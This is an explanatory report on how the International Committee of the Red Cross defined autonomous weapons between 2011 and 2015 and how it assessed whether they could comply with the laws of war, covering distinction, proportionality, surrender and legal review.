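# The Red Cross and autonomous weapons, 2011 to 2015

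## How the ICRC took up autonomous weapons in 2011

An autonomous weapon, as most people now use the term, selects a target and attacks it without a human deciding on that attack. Navies have long used something similar but cruder, mines that respond to the sound, magnetism or pressure of a passing ship. By 2011 armed drones were in wide use, each controlled by a person, and engineers and lawyers had begun to ask what would happen if that person were removed. In September of that year Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), raised the question in public. Over the next four years the ICRC developed a definition of autonomous weapons, explained why it doubted that they could comply with the laws of war, and asked states to be careful, though it did not ask for a ban until 2021.

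### What the ICRC can and cannot do

After seeing what munitions did to soldiers at the Battle of Solferino in 1859, Henry Dunant founded the ICRC with four other citizens of Geneva. The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC, which is neither a state nor a court, a humanitarian role in wartime. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement also charge it with working for the understanding and faithful application of international humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war. It may also prepare new law, but only states can adopt it, and they do not always want what the ICRC has prepared. Before the treaty talks that led to the two Additional Protocols of 1977, the ICRC favoured parallel rules for civil wars and wars between states. According to the ICRC's *The 1977 Protocols*, that hope was already gone after the first meeting of government experts in 1971.

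The same limit applies when the ICRC interprets existing law. Between 2003 and 2008 it worked with some 50 legal experts on when a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection from attack. It published the answer as recommendations and stated that they did not change any binding rule. Governments and armies take such interpretations seriously, but they are free to disagree. When the ICRC takes a position on a weapon, it tells governments how it reads the law and what it would like them to do, but it does not change whether the weapon is lawful.

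### The rules at stake

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states. The great majority of states are party to it, though the United States is not, and many of its rules also bind non-parties as customary law.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness) may not be attacked either. Under the same principle, a state may not use a weapon that it cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects it cannot limit as the law requires.

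Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

Under the rules on precautions in attack, those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The drafters plainly had people in mind, so the wording fits poorly when a machine makes the decision.

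Article 36 of the Protocol applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) sets out the steps of this review. Reviewers first look for a treaty or custom that bans or restricts the weapon. If they find none, they ask whether its normal or expected use would break the general rules. Where no rule covers the case, they turn to the Martens Clause, which leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899.

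Legal review is a weaker safeguard in practice than on paper, because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish what it finds. When the ICRC wrote its guide, only six states had made their review procedures available to it. France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews but had not released the instructions.

### The International Conference and its challenges reports

The ICRC's main regular opportunity to raise such matters with governments is the International Conference, the periodic meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement with the states party to the Geneva Conventions. Since 2003 the ICRC has written a report for it on problems that current wars pose for IHL. The ICRC uses these working documents, called "challenges reports", to describe a problem, prompt states to think about it, and announce its own views and plans. The first two went to the conferences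 of December 2003 and November 2007.

The third is the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011), to which the ICRC has since dated its first concerns about autonomous weapons. Kellenberger's speech came a few weeks earlier, but the rest of the earlier record supports the ICRC's dating. The executive summary of the 2011 report lists new technologies of warfare among the issues that the 2003 and 2007 reports had not addressed. Under the 2006 guide, reviewers are to examine the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's "targeting mechanism", which would cover an autonomous weapon, but the guide contains nothing on autonomous, robotic or even unmanned systems.

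Kellenberger (2008), in *140th Anniversary of the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration*, listed chemistry, directed energy, nanotechnology and biotechnology, "to name but a few", as sciences that might produce worrying new weapons. He warned that some advances might escape human control, but he did not mention robots. The ICRC's 2011 report quotes a 2009 statement of his, which is about heavy explosive weapons in towns.

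### The San Remo round table

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, a training and research body in San Remo, Italy, holds a round table with the ICRC every September. They chose new weapon technologies as the theme of the 34th, held on 8–10 September 2011. Peter Maurer, a Swiss state secretary who would succeed Kellenberger at the ICRC in 2012, told the opening session he hoped the challenges report that autumn would include the round table's unresolved questions.

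*International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012) contains Kellenberger's keynote and the closing remarks of his colleague Philip Spoerri. The keynote started from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grammes. They did so on the general ground that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that weapons that uselessly aggravate suffering go beyond this aim. Kellenberger traced two kinds of weapons law back to the declaration: general rules that apply to every weapon, including weapons nobody has thought of yet, and treaties against particular weapons, such as chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

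Kellenberger began his San Remo talk about weapons that did not exist yet by citing the Declaration, which had prohibited a bullet no army had used in battle. He had reminded an audience of this in 2008, noting that the state that developed the bullet had initiated the ban. The ICRC (2026) now cites the Declaration as a precedent for prohibiting weapons before they spread, but at San Remo Kellenberger said only that the imperative behind it still held.

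He then discussed cyber operations, remote-controlled weapons such as drones, and finally, in "a few words", robots. From remote-controlled weapons to robots, people move steadily further from the attack. A drone has a distant operator. An automated weapon, such as a sentry gun, works by itself once someone has deployed it. An autonomous weapon, as he used the term that day, would also learn or adapt, and no army had one.

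The other speakers on robots disagreed sharply, according to the proceedings, *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2012). The day after the keynote, Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist with funding from the US Army, hypothesised that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers in narrow circumstances. He argued that a robot has no right of self-defence, so it could accept risks to protect civilians that a soldier might not, and that engineers could leave out anger and fear. He cited a survey in which 17 per cent of American soldiers and marines back from Iraq agreed that all non-combatants should count as insurgents. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that permits or blocks lethal force. He had tried it only in simulation, called the work so far "baby steps", and spoke of capabilities ten to twenty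 years away. He also advised against lethal autonomy in counter-insurgency, where civilians are everywhere.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought this relied on technology that might never be developed. He said that vision software could recognise a human shape but would mistake a mannequin or a dancing bear for a person, and that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to program. He called autonomous armed robots indiscriminate weapons and urged the United Nations to consider prohibiting them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The meeting where the ICRC first spoke therefore already included a proposal for a ban.

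William Boothby, a Royal Air Force lawyer, took a position between the two. No treaty or custom specifically restricted autonomous attack, and he thought that suitable sensors and software might satisfy the rule of distinction. He saw proportionality as harder to satisfy because he knew of no machine that could weigh civilian losses against military advantage, although planners might be able to do this before launch if the target was far from civilians. Eugene Miasnikov, an arms-control researcher from Moscow, asked whether humankind could delegate the decision to use lethal weapons at all, but he spent more time on drone reliability, arms races and terrorism.

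Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor, and Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, closed the meeting. Heintschel von Heinegg sided with those who found existing law sufficient and rejected calls for a new treaty, though he conceded that the requirements of distinction and precautions would be demanding for autonomous systems. Spoerri identified five recurring themes: uncertainty about the facts, the growing distance between soldier and battlefield, poor information about the civilian harm that weapons already cause, responsibility, and the idea that technology is neither good nor bad in itself. He was calmer than Sharkey and less sure than Heintschel von Heinegg that existing law was sufficient.

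### From the speech to the report

The October report went to the 31st International Conference, which met in Geneva from 28 November to 1 December 2011. The report has about four pages on new technologies, with more than half of that space on cyber warfare and less than a page on autonomous weapon systems.

Much of that page repeats the speech, including a nearly identical definition. In both texts the ICRC calls the task of building a lawful autonomous weapon "a monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible" and expects deployment to mean "a paradigm shift". The section on new technologies omits the speech's history, including the reference to St Petersburg, and opens with the point that IHL applies to new weapons.

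The best-known change concerns the claim about ethical robots. Kellenberger had said that a robot "could be programmed to behave more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human, and had then asked what would follow if reliable programming proved impossible. In the report, the ICRC said only that such a robot may be possible "in theory" and that there was "no evidence yet" for it. It also explained that people might believe in the idea because robots do not grieve for colleagues or act from self-interest, and because human soldiers' record of respecting the law is "far from perfect".

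The report also dropped a legal argument in favour of robots, which is arguably the more important change. Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, had pointed out that cyber operations, remote-controlled weapons or robots might sometimes harm fewer civilians than conventional weapons. In such cases, he said, one could argue that the duty of precaution requires a commander to consider using them. The report repeats this argument almost word for word, but only for cyber operations.

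The ICRC also asked states whether it is morally acceptable to delegate life-and-death choices to machines, and who is responsible if the use of such a weapon leads to a war crime: the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander. Kellenberger had referred to these questions only in general terms, as legal, ethical and societal issues.

The report also went a little further than Kellenberger on the state of the law. He had wondered whether existing rules were clear enough for new technologies and noted that states sometimes adopt more specific ones. In the report, the ICRC wrote that existing rules left some of the problems under-regulated and "might need to be elaborated". This is weak evidence that it wanted new law on autonomous weapons, because the sentence covers all the new technologies together, including cyber warfare. In a companion report to the same conference, the ICRC named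 four areas where it wanted stronger law (detainees, displaced people, the environment, and compliance with IHL), and weapons were not among them.

The round table may have caused these changes, since the timing and some of the wording fit. The reasons the ICRC gave for the ethical robot resemble Arkin's, and the doubt about evidence resembles Sharkey's. Near the end of the section, the ICRC also wrote that the crucial question was not whether new technologies are good or bad in themselves. This idea was absent from the keynote but prominent in Spoerri's closing remarks. However, people usually start drafting a conference report well before the month on its cover, and ordinary legal editing could explain the words "in theory" just as well.

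### The steps from 2011 to 2015

- **8–10 September 2011:** Kellenberger raises automated and autonomous weapons at San Remo.
- **October 2011:** The ICRC issues its third challenges report, with a short passage on autonomous weapon systems.
- **28 November–1 December 2011:** The 31st International Conference meets in Geneva.
- **July 2012:** Maurer succeeds Kellenberger as president of the ICRC.
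- **Summer 2012:** The *International Review of the Red Cross* dates to this season its issue *New technologies and warfare* (2012), which includes a paper on banning autonomous weapons.
- **November 2013:** The states party to the CCW agree to hold expert talks on autonomous weapons.
- **March 2014:** The ICRC holds its own expert meeting on the subject in Geneva.
- **May 2014:** The first CCW expert talks take place.
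- **November 2014:** The ICRC publishes the report of its March meeting.
- **April 2015:** The second round of CCW talks takes place.
- **October 2015:** The ICRC completes its next challenges report, the ICRC's *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015).
- **8–10 December 2015:** The 32nd International Conference receives that report in Geneva.

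## How the ICRC's definition changed between 2011 and 2015

In October 2011 the ICRC wrote that autonomous systems had "not yet been weaponized". In May 2014 it told governments that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves were already in use. The two statements differ mainly because the ICRC had changed what it counted as autonomous. New technology played very little part, since armed forces had operated many of these weapons for years.

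### The scale of 2011

In its 2011 report the ICRC used the same three categories as Kellenberger's speech: remote-controlled, automated and autonomous weapons. A person must activate, direct and fire a remote-controlled weapon, such as an armed drone, even if they do so from a distance, so the operator and the operator's side in the war remain responsible for obeying the law. The ICRC worried that distance could make abuses more likely, and that an operator who supervised several systems or received large amounts of contradictory data might not be able to apply the rules properly.

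An automated weapon, once deployed, detects a particular type of target and then fires or detonates by itself. The ICRC's three examples were automated sentry guns, certain anti-vehicle landmines, and sensor-fused munitions, which search for an object such as a tank after launch. The sentry gun it described asks an intruder for a password and may or may not fire, depending on the answer.

The ICRC described an autonomous weapon as one that "can learn or adapt its functioning in response to changing circumstances" around it. It added that a "truly autonomous" weapon would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing international humanitarian law. This mixes a description of a machine with a legal standard. A weapon that learned from its surroundings but could not tell a soldier from a farmer would fit the description but fail the legal standard. The ICRC also noted that research on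 autonomous weapons was receiving considerable funding.

Even then, the distinction between automated and autonomous weapons made little legal difference. The ICRC asked whether an automated sentry gun could tell a civilian from a combatant and how such weapons could weigh civilian harm, and it asked nearly the same questions about autonomous weapons on the same page and the next.

### The expert meeting of March 2014

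The ICRC reconsidered the scale when it prepared a meeting of experts in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014. Twenty-one states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea, sent government experts. Thirteen independent experts also attended: roboticists, lawyers, ethicists, and people from the United Nations and non-governmental organisations. Arkin and Sharkey, who had disagreed at San Remo, both gave presentations. The sessions covered civilian robotics, existing weapons, law, accountability and ethics.

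The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. This probably helped officials to speak freely, but the summary that the ICRC (2014) published on 9 May attributes views to "speakers" and "participants", so a reader cannot tell which governments held them. The ICRC presented the highlights to the first CCW talks four days later. The full report, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), followed in November. It contains eight of the experts' presentations, under their names, and an edited version of the background paper that participants had received beforehand.

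The new definition comes from that background paper. Three members of the ICRC's legal division drafted the paper: science adviser Neil Davison and lawyers Nathalie Weizmann and Isabel Robinson. They warned that the paper did not necessarily represent the ICRC's institutional position, and the ICRC described the definition as one adopted for the purposes of the meeting. The ICRC did not put the definition forward as its own proposal until its 2015 report.

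### From learning to critical functions

Davison and his colleagues began with the three categories commonly used in the literature on military robots (remote-controlled, automated and autonomous), which are close to the ICRC's own 2011 scale. One problem was that a single weapon can fit several categories at once. An armed drone may take off, navigate and land by itself while a person chooses the target and fires. Davison's group therefore proposed looking only at the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Under this test, a stationary gun that finds and shoots its own targets is an autonomous weapon, but a drone is not one just because it flies itself.

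The ICRC also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between automated and autonomous weapons. Both can select and attack targets within limits that people have programmed, and even a very sophisticated machine cannot act outside its software. The only difference the ICRC could see was the "degree of 'freedom'" with which the weapon selects and attacks targets.

One speaker at the meeting defended a technical distinction between automatic systems, which follow fixed rules, and autonomous systems, which reason with probabilities and so introduce uncertainty. But the speaker also expected future military systems to be hybrids of the two, which rather supports the drafters. The old meaning partly survives later in the paper, where autonomous systems are described as adaptable and therefore "necessarily unpredictable". That is true of a machine that learns but much less true of a gun that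 follows fixed rules. Adaptability clearly affects how risky a weapon is, but it works badly as a boundary because nobody can say how much of it makes an automated weapon autonomous.

In its 2015 report the ICRC made "autonomous weapon system" an "umbrella term" for any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers using force against it, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The 2014 list had treated acquiring and tracking as separate critical functions. Some drones already automated part of that work, so they could arguably have been called partly autonomous weapons. Under the 2015 definition a weapon has to both select and attack, which clearly excludes a drone whose operator fires the missile.

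### The American and Human Rights Watch definitions

The ICRC was moving towards a definition that others already used. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, November 2012) defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This included supervised systems, which an operator can stop. The directive defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon could still find and track potential targets for the operator, or home in on a chosen target after launch.

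Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that wanted a ban, had published its own categories in *Losing Humanity* two days before the directive. The report classified weapons by whether a human must order each use of force ("in the loop"), can override the machine ("on the loop") or has no input ("out of the loop"). It used the term "fully autonomous weapon" for the last group and for weapons with so little human supervision that they are out of the loop in practice.

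The two definitions sound alike but cover different weapons. Only the Pentagon's includes a defensive gun that an operator is watching. This is why Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) could describe fully autonomous weapons as ones that "do not yet exist", while the directive regulated autonomous weapons already in service. The ICRC's 2014 definition is much closer to the Pentagon's, since it covers weapons that select and attack "with or without human oversight".

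The ICRC presented its test as the common element in the American definition, the Human Rights Watch definitions, UN expert Christof Heyns's definition (which largely borrowed the American wording) and its own 2011 definitions. This slightly overstates the similarity to the 2011 definitions, because the one for an autonomous weapon mentions neither selecting nor attacking, though the one for an automated weapon comes close to both.

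### Five weapons under both definitions

The effect of the change is easiest to see with real weapons, most of them from the 2014 paper.

The Samsung SGR-A1 is a sentry gun with a machine gun and a grenade launcher. In semi-automatic mode it identifies a target and signals to a remote operator, who authorises the attack. In automatic mode it apparently selects and attacks targets by itself. The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun that defends a ship by detecting, tracking and shooting at incoming threats, and Iron Dome is a similar land-based system that uses interceptor missiles. Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks the radar with its built-in warhead. The Predator drone carries two missiles, which a remote operator fires. An anti-vehicle mine explodes when a vehicle sets it off.

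| Weapon | ICRC, 2011 | US directive, 2012 | ICRC, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun in automatic mode | Automated | Autonomous (human-supervised if an operator can stop it) | Autonomous |
| Phalanx or Iron Dome | Automated | Human-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| Harpy | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Predator drone | Remote-controlled | Semi-autonomous at most | Not autonomous |
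| Anti-vehicle mine | Automated (certain types) | Outside the directive | Unclear |

The ICRC did not discuss defensive guns or loitering munitions in 2011, so this report places them in that column by applying the ICRC's definition from that year. Both fit the definition well because they detect a set type of target and then fire or explode. Three of the five weapons therefore moved from automated to autonomous without any change to the weapons themselves.

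The sentry gun's classification depends on its mode. In semi-automatic mode a person authorises the attack, so the gun does not meet the 2015 definition. The drone's classification could also change. The ICRC noted that if a remote-controlled weapon gained the ability to select and attack targets on its own, it would become autonomous, whatever people called it.

Mines are harder to classify. The 2015 wording includes "detect" under "select", and a mine certainly detects a vehicle and attacks it without human intervention. But the ICRC also described an autonomous weapon as using "its sensors, programming and weapon(s)" to take over targeting, and a simple pressure mine has no programming. It is also hard to argue that a mine selects the truck that happens to drive over it. The US directive avoids the problem by expressly excluding mines. The ICRC listed certain anti-vehicle mines as automated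 in 2011, but left mines out of both its 2014 inventory and its 2015 list of existing autonomous weapons without giving a reason.

The ICRC has since counted mines as autonomous weapons. In 2021 it noted that people had described mines as "crude" autonomous weapons, and it said that autonomous weapons "fire themselves when triggered by an object or person", which describes a mine well. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists mines first among the weapons that match the definition, and includes weight among the signals that can trigger a strike. Mines probably met the definition in 2015 too, but the ICRC had not yet taken a position on whether they did.

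### The weapons already in use

Using the new test, Davison and his colleagues surveyed existing weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They found the most autonomy in stationary weapons, chiefly defences against missiles, rockets, mortars and aircraft, which many countries operated. Mobile robots had much less. About 20 countries had developed or acquired drones that could carry weapons, but as far as anyone knew, a person still made the decision to attack. The US Army had sent an armed ground robot, Talon SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007, but it was remote-controlled, stayed in a fixed position and apparently never fired.

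In its 2015 summary, the ICRC said that most autonomous weapons in use were defensive, attacked vehicles and other objects rather than people, and operated in simple and relatively predictable surroundings. Most also seemed to have a human operator watching in real time.

The evidence for these findings is thin. The 2014 drafters relied mainly on American and British sources because those were public, and they had little technical information about how the weapons selected targets. Some entries repeat manufacturers' claims. For example, in 2015 the ICRC listed the sentry guns among existing weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, but the ICRC (2016) reported that the ones in use apparently still depended on remote control to start an attack.

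Not all weapons that selected their own targets were supervised defences. Some missiles fly to an area and then pick out a target with their own sensors, and loitering munitions search a wider area for longer. In 2016 the ICRC added to these examples torpedoes that wait underwater for long periods, where an operator may struggle to reach them with an order to stop.

Human supervision can also fail. The 2014 paper describes how a US Patriot air defence system in Iraq misidentified friendly aircraft as incoming rockets in 2003 and shot down two. Military researchers blamed this on automating too many functions without enough thought about how operators would monitor them, and on operators trusting the system too much. An operator who has only seconds to override a gun may contribute very little, so the gun could count as fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's definition even though someone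 supervises it.

### What the wider definition gained and cost

The new definition mainly helped by letting governments discuss weapons they knew. Machines that learn were still in the future, so optimists and pessimists about robotics could disagree about them indefinitely. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), its statement to the first CCW talks, called the scope "deliberately broad" and argued that current technology might raise legal and ethical concerns too. It suggested that states share their legal reviews of existing weapons, since the limits on a ship's gun might show how much autonomy people accept, and where. The new definition also makes evasion harder, because under the 2011 scale a government could have said that its weapon was merely automated since it did not learn.

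The term now covers both a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea and a hypothetical robot that hunts people through a city, so knowing that a weapon is autonomous is no longer enough to judge whether it is a concern. A ban on the whole category would also prohibit the Phalanx and Iron Dome, defences that many states rely on and that the ICRC was treating as possible examples of acceptable autonomy.

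The conclusion about a total ban follows from the ICRC's definition, but the ICRC did not argue it in these texts, either as a reason for choosing the definition or as an argument against a ban. When it defended the broad definition in 2016, it wrote that looking at real weapons would help to establish what makes some of them acceptable. It acknowledged that others preferred a narrow definition tied to the weapons of greatest concern, and that some of them wanted to separate "highly automated" weapons from autonomous ones. It replied that many experts saw no clear technical difference between the two and that the core legal and ethical questions were the same.

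A broad definition can coexist with strict rules if the rules distinguish between uses, as those in the 2012 US directive did. The directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets. Most other lethal uses needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment.

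The ICRC still uses essentially its 2015 definition. In the position paper it issued in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, autonomous weapons "select and engage" targets without human intervention and need not involve artificial intelligence. The Pentagon has also kept its definition. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the only change to it in the 2023 version of the directive is the removal of the word "human" before "operator".

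The ability to learn, which defined an autonomous weapon in 2011, is no longer part of the ICRC's definition, but it now bears on which weapons the ICRC wants prohibited. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it is especially concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation. It also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons, including missile defences.

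## Whether the weapons could comply with the laws of war

In 2011 Kellenberger called building a lawful autonomous weapon "a monumental programming challenge". Four years later the ICRC had "serious doubts" that anyone could develop and use such weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". The exception mattered because the ICRC's definition by then covered ships' guns and missile defences already in service.

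Most of the reasoning behind the 2015 wording is in the ICRC's 2014 background paper, in which Davison and his colleagues considered each rule separately. They relied on a distinction between quantitative and qualitative judgements. A machine could measure an object and compare it with a stored pattern, but programmers did not know how to make it judge what the object meant in context.

### Telling who and what may be attacked

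A tank or a combat aircraft is a lawful target in practically any war. The drafters accepted that a weapon could recognise one by its shape and size if there was little else nearby to confuse it. The British defence ministry had similarly said in its doctrine on drones that a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" against distinct targets in uncluttered surroundings, but it expected future drones would have to work over cities and coasts.

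Schools and apartment blocks are harder for an autonomous weapon to classify. They are civilian objects unless they make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and attacking them would offer a definite military advantage at that moment. If soldiers using a school leave an hour after the weapon's launch, the school becomes a civilian object again but may look the same to a sensor.

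A weapon that looks for a uniform and a gun would find soldiers, but also armed police officers and hunters, who are normally civilians. In many wars the fighters wear no uniform, so the attacker has to decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the hostilities. To count as direct participation under the ICRC's guidance, an act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause it directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. In an example from the ICRC's recent position paper, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be attacked during the theft. A camera would record the same act in both cases. A human guard might not know the motive either, and the 2014 document acknowledges that people also find these criteria difficult.

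### Surrender and doubt

Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", but does not list the gestures that count. The usual examples are raised hands, a discarded weapon and a white flag. According to the position paper, however, France and Belgium treat the flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

Boothby, whom the ICRC drafters quoted, thought that a decision about surrender that was difficult for a pilot became "unlikely bordering on impossible" for an autonomous weapon. He concluded that using such a weapon would be unlawful unless the rule on surrender was clearly irrelevant to the mission, as it would be for a gun that shoots down rockets. The drafters also asked whether anyone can surrender to a machine. The side that accepts a surrender must protect its prisoners and treat the wounded, which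 seemed to require people.

The ICRC has since made the more serious charge that an army using large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury might be denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC (2026) raised this possibility again in an August working paper.

The Protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to presume that the person is one. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), his reply to Human Rights Watch, that doubt bars an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Software represents doubt as a number. Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire told the 2014 meeting that an image-recognition program might identify a blue car with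 90 per cent certainty, and that a robot would then base further conclusions on uncertain ones like this.

Suppose a weapon calculates a 90 per cent probability that a person is an adult, 90 per cent that the person has a rifle, and 90 per cent that the person is in uniform. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three are correct is only 73 per cent, and the person could still be a police officer. The treaty does not set a percentage that would be enough. Schmitt believed that an algorithm could in theory compute doubt, but that it would be difficult to decide how much doubt should stop an attack.

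### The tank and the harm threshold

The rule of proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage. The drafters used an example from Schmitt to show how much the result depends on circumstances. An attack on a tank that is about to fire may be lawful even though it will probably kill some civilians, but a similar number of deaths may be excessive if the tank poses no immediate threat.

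Schmitt saw no reason why an autonomous weapon could not estimate civilian harm as reliably as the US military already did with its "collateral damage estimate methodology". This method takes account of a weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that civilians are present. The estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, but it does not settle whether the attack is lawful. The expected harm must also be weighed against the attack's military advantage, which Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to assess well in the near future. He therefore suggested that people could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target, and that an operator could adjust it as the battle changed.

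Suppose, for example, that an attack on a tank would probably kill three civilians, and that the commander judges up to five deaths acceptable if the tank is about to fire, but no more than one if it poses no threat.

| Pre-set maximum | Tank about to fire | Tank posing no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Five deaths | Attacks lawfully | Attacks unlawfully |
| One death | Holds fire, though an attack would be lawful | Holds fire, as the law requires |

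The operator can lower the maximum from five to one when the tanks stop fighting, but only if the operator learns of the change in time and can still communicate with the weapon. If one tank is about to fire while another stands idle in the next street, no single setting is right for both. The weapon would have to assess which tank mattered more to the battle, a judgement the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

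A very low maximum prevents most unlawful attacks but also many lawful ones. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, accepted this and wrote that the values would have to be extremely conservative. Davison and his colleagues concluded that armed forces would have to limit autonomous weapons to cases where the risk to civilians was minimal. The two sides were therefore closer on proportionality in practice than their general statements suggest.

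Schmitt also pointed out that the law requires attackers to be reasonable, not perfect, and that soldiers also make mistakes when something unexpected happens. This is a fair defence of an occasional error, but not of a setting that would foreseeably go out of date. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva who was generally hopeful about these weapons, told the 2014 meeting that a machine would need constant updates because military advantage keeps changing with the commander's plans and the fighting on both sides. He considered this the most serious legal argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous for long periods.

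### Precautions and cancelling an attack

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. An autonomous weapon may search for hours before it finds a target, and by then civilians may have arrived. Boothby compared this with a cruise missile on a long flight, whose launch remains lawful if the decision to launch was reasonable given the information available at the time. The drafters replied that the comparison is limited, because a commander who sends out a weapon to search for a long time can already foresee that the surroundings will change.

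The obvious remedy, letting a person stop the weapon, may not work because the weapon could process information too quickly for anyone to intervene. Boothby thought the attacker would still have to take any precaution that was feasible with a conventional weapon, even if it was impossible with an autonomous one.

The drafters also revived Kellenberger's argument that the law might require a commander to consider using a robot if it would clearly cause less civilian harm. The ICRC did not repeat this argument in 2015. In its position paper, it drew the opposite conclusion from the same rule: a commander may have to choose another weapon if it would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

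### The case for the machines

At the 2014 meeting, Arkin added to the reasons for hope he had given in his San Remo talk. He said robots might have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls, and need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. As an example, he cited the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expected robots eventually to obey the law better than soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily".

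Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, wrote that his first feeling was hope, perhaps because he had seen so many violations by people in real wars. He thought it more reasonable to expect compliance from someone building a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier in battle. He also argued that targeting law requires an objective assessment of facts rather than subjective judgements, and he told the Geneva meeting that an agreed formula for proportionality would help human soldiers too. But he assumed, rather than showed, that engineers could one day build a machine able to gather the necessary facts. For the time being he suggested using autonomous weapons only against declared hostile forces in intense fighting where no proportionality assessment was needed. The weapons would still have to recognise surrender.

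Schmitt accepted that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful but denied that all of them would be, and he wanted lawyers to judge each weapon and each use separately.

In 2015 the ICRC said that the assessments required by the laws of war are "inherently qualitative" and will continue to need "unique human reasoning and judgement". It did not explain why only a human can make a qualitative judgement, or compare machines with the record of human soldiers. It also limited its doubts to "the foreseeable future", which suggests that better technology might resolve them. Technology could not do so if the judgement is uniquely human, but the ICRC used both arguments without choosing between them.

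Some participants in the 2014 meeting replied that remote-controlled weapons offer many of the same advantages as autonomous ones. A drone's operator is also safe from enemy fire, and so has less reason to shoot first. This weakens Arkin's argument about self-preservation, though remote control does not help when communications fail or an attack comes too fast for a person to respond.

Lawyers still disagree about whether autonomous weapons could comply. In *Beyond the Ban*, Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller compared the weapons with human soldiers and called those who think the weapons will never comply "techno-pessimists". In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller replied to his critics and doubted that they would ever agree about the weapons' potential. The ICRC now says that military AI often increases the risks to civilians. That statement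 also covers cyber operations and software that advises commanders, so it does not settle whether an autonomous weapon would do better than a soldier.

### What a legal review has to establish

According to the ICRC, a state that makes a weapon should carry out the legal review that Article 36 requires at the design stage, during development and before production. A state that buys a weapon should review it before agreeing to the purchase, and a state that modifies a weapon should review the change as early as possible.

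Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and need not imagine every possible misuse. For an autonomous weapon, they must know what it is meant to attack, where it will operate, and how its sensors and software will behave there. If they find it lawful only in some circumstances, they must write those limits into the instructions and rules of engagement. If the limits are too narrow or complicated, it may be better to prohibit the weapon.

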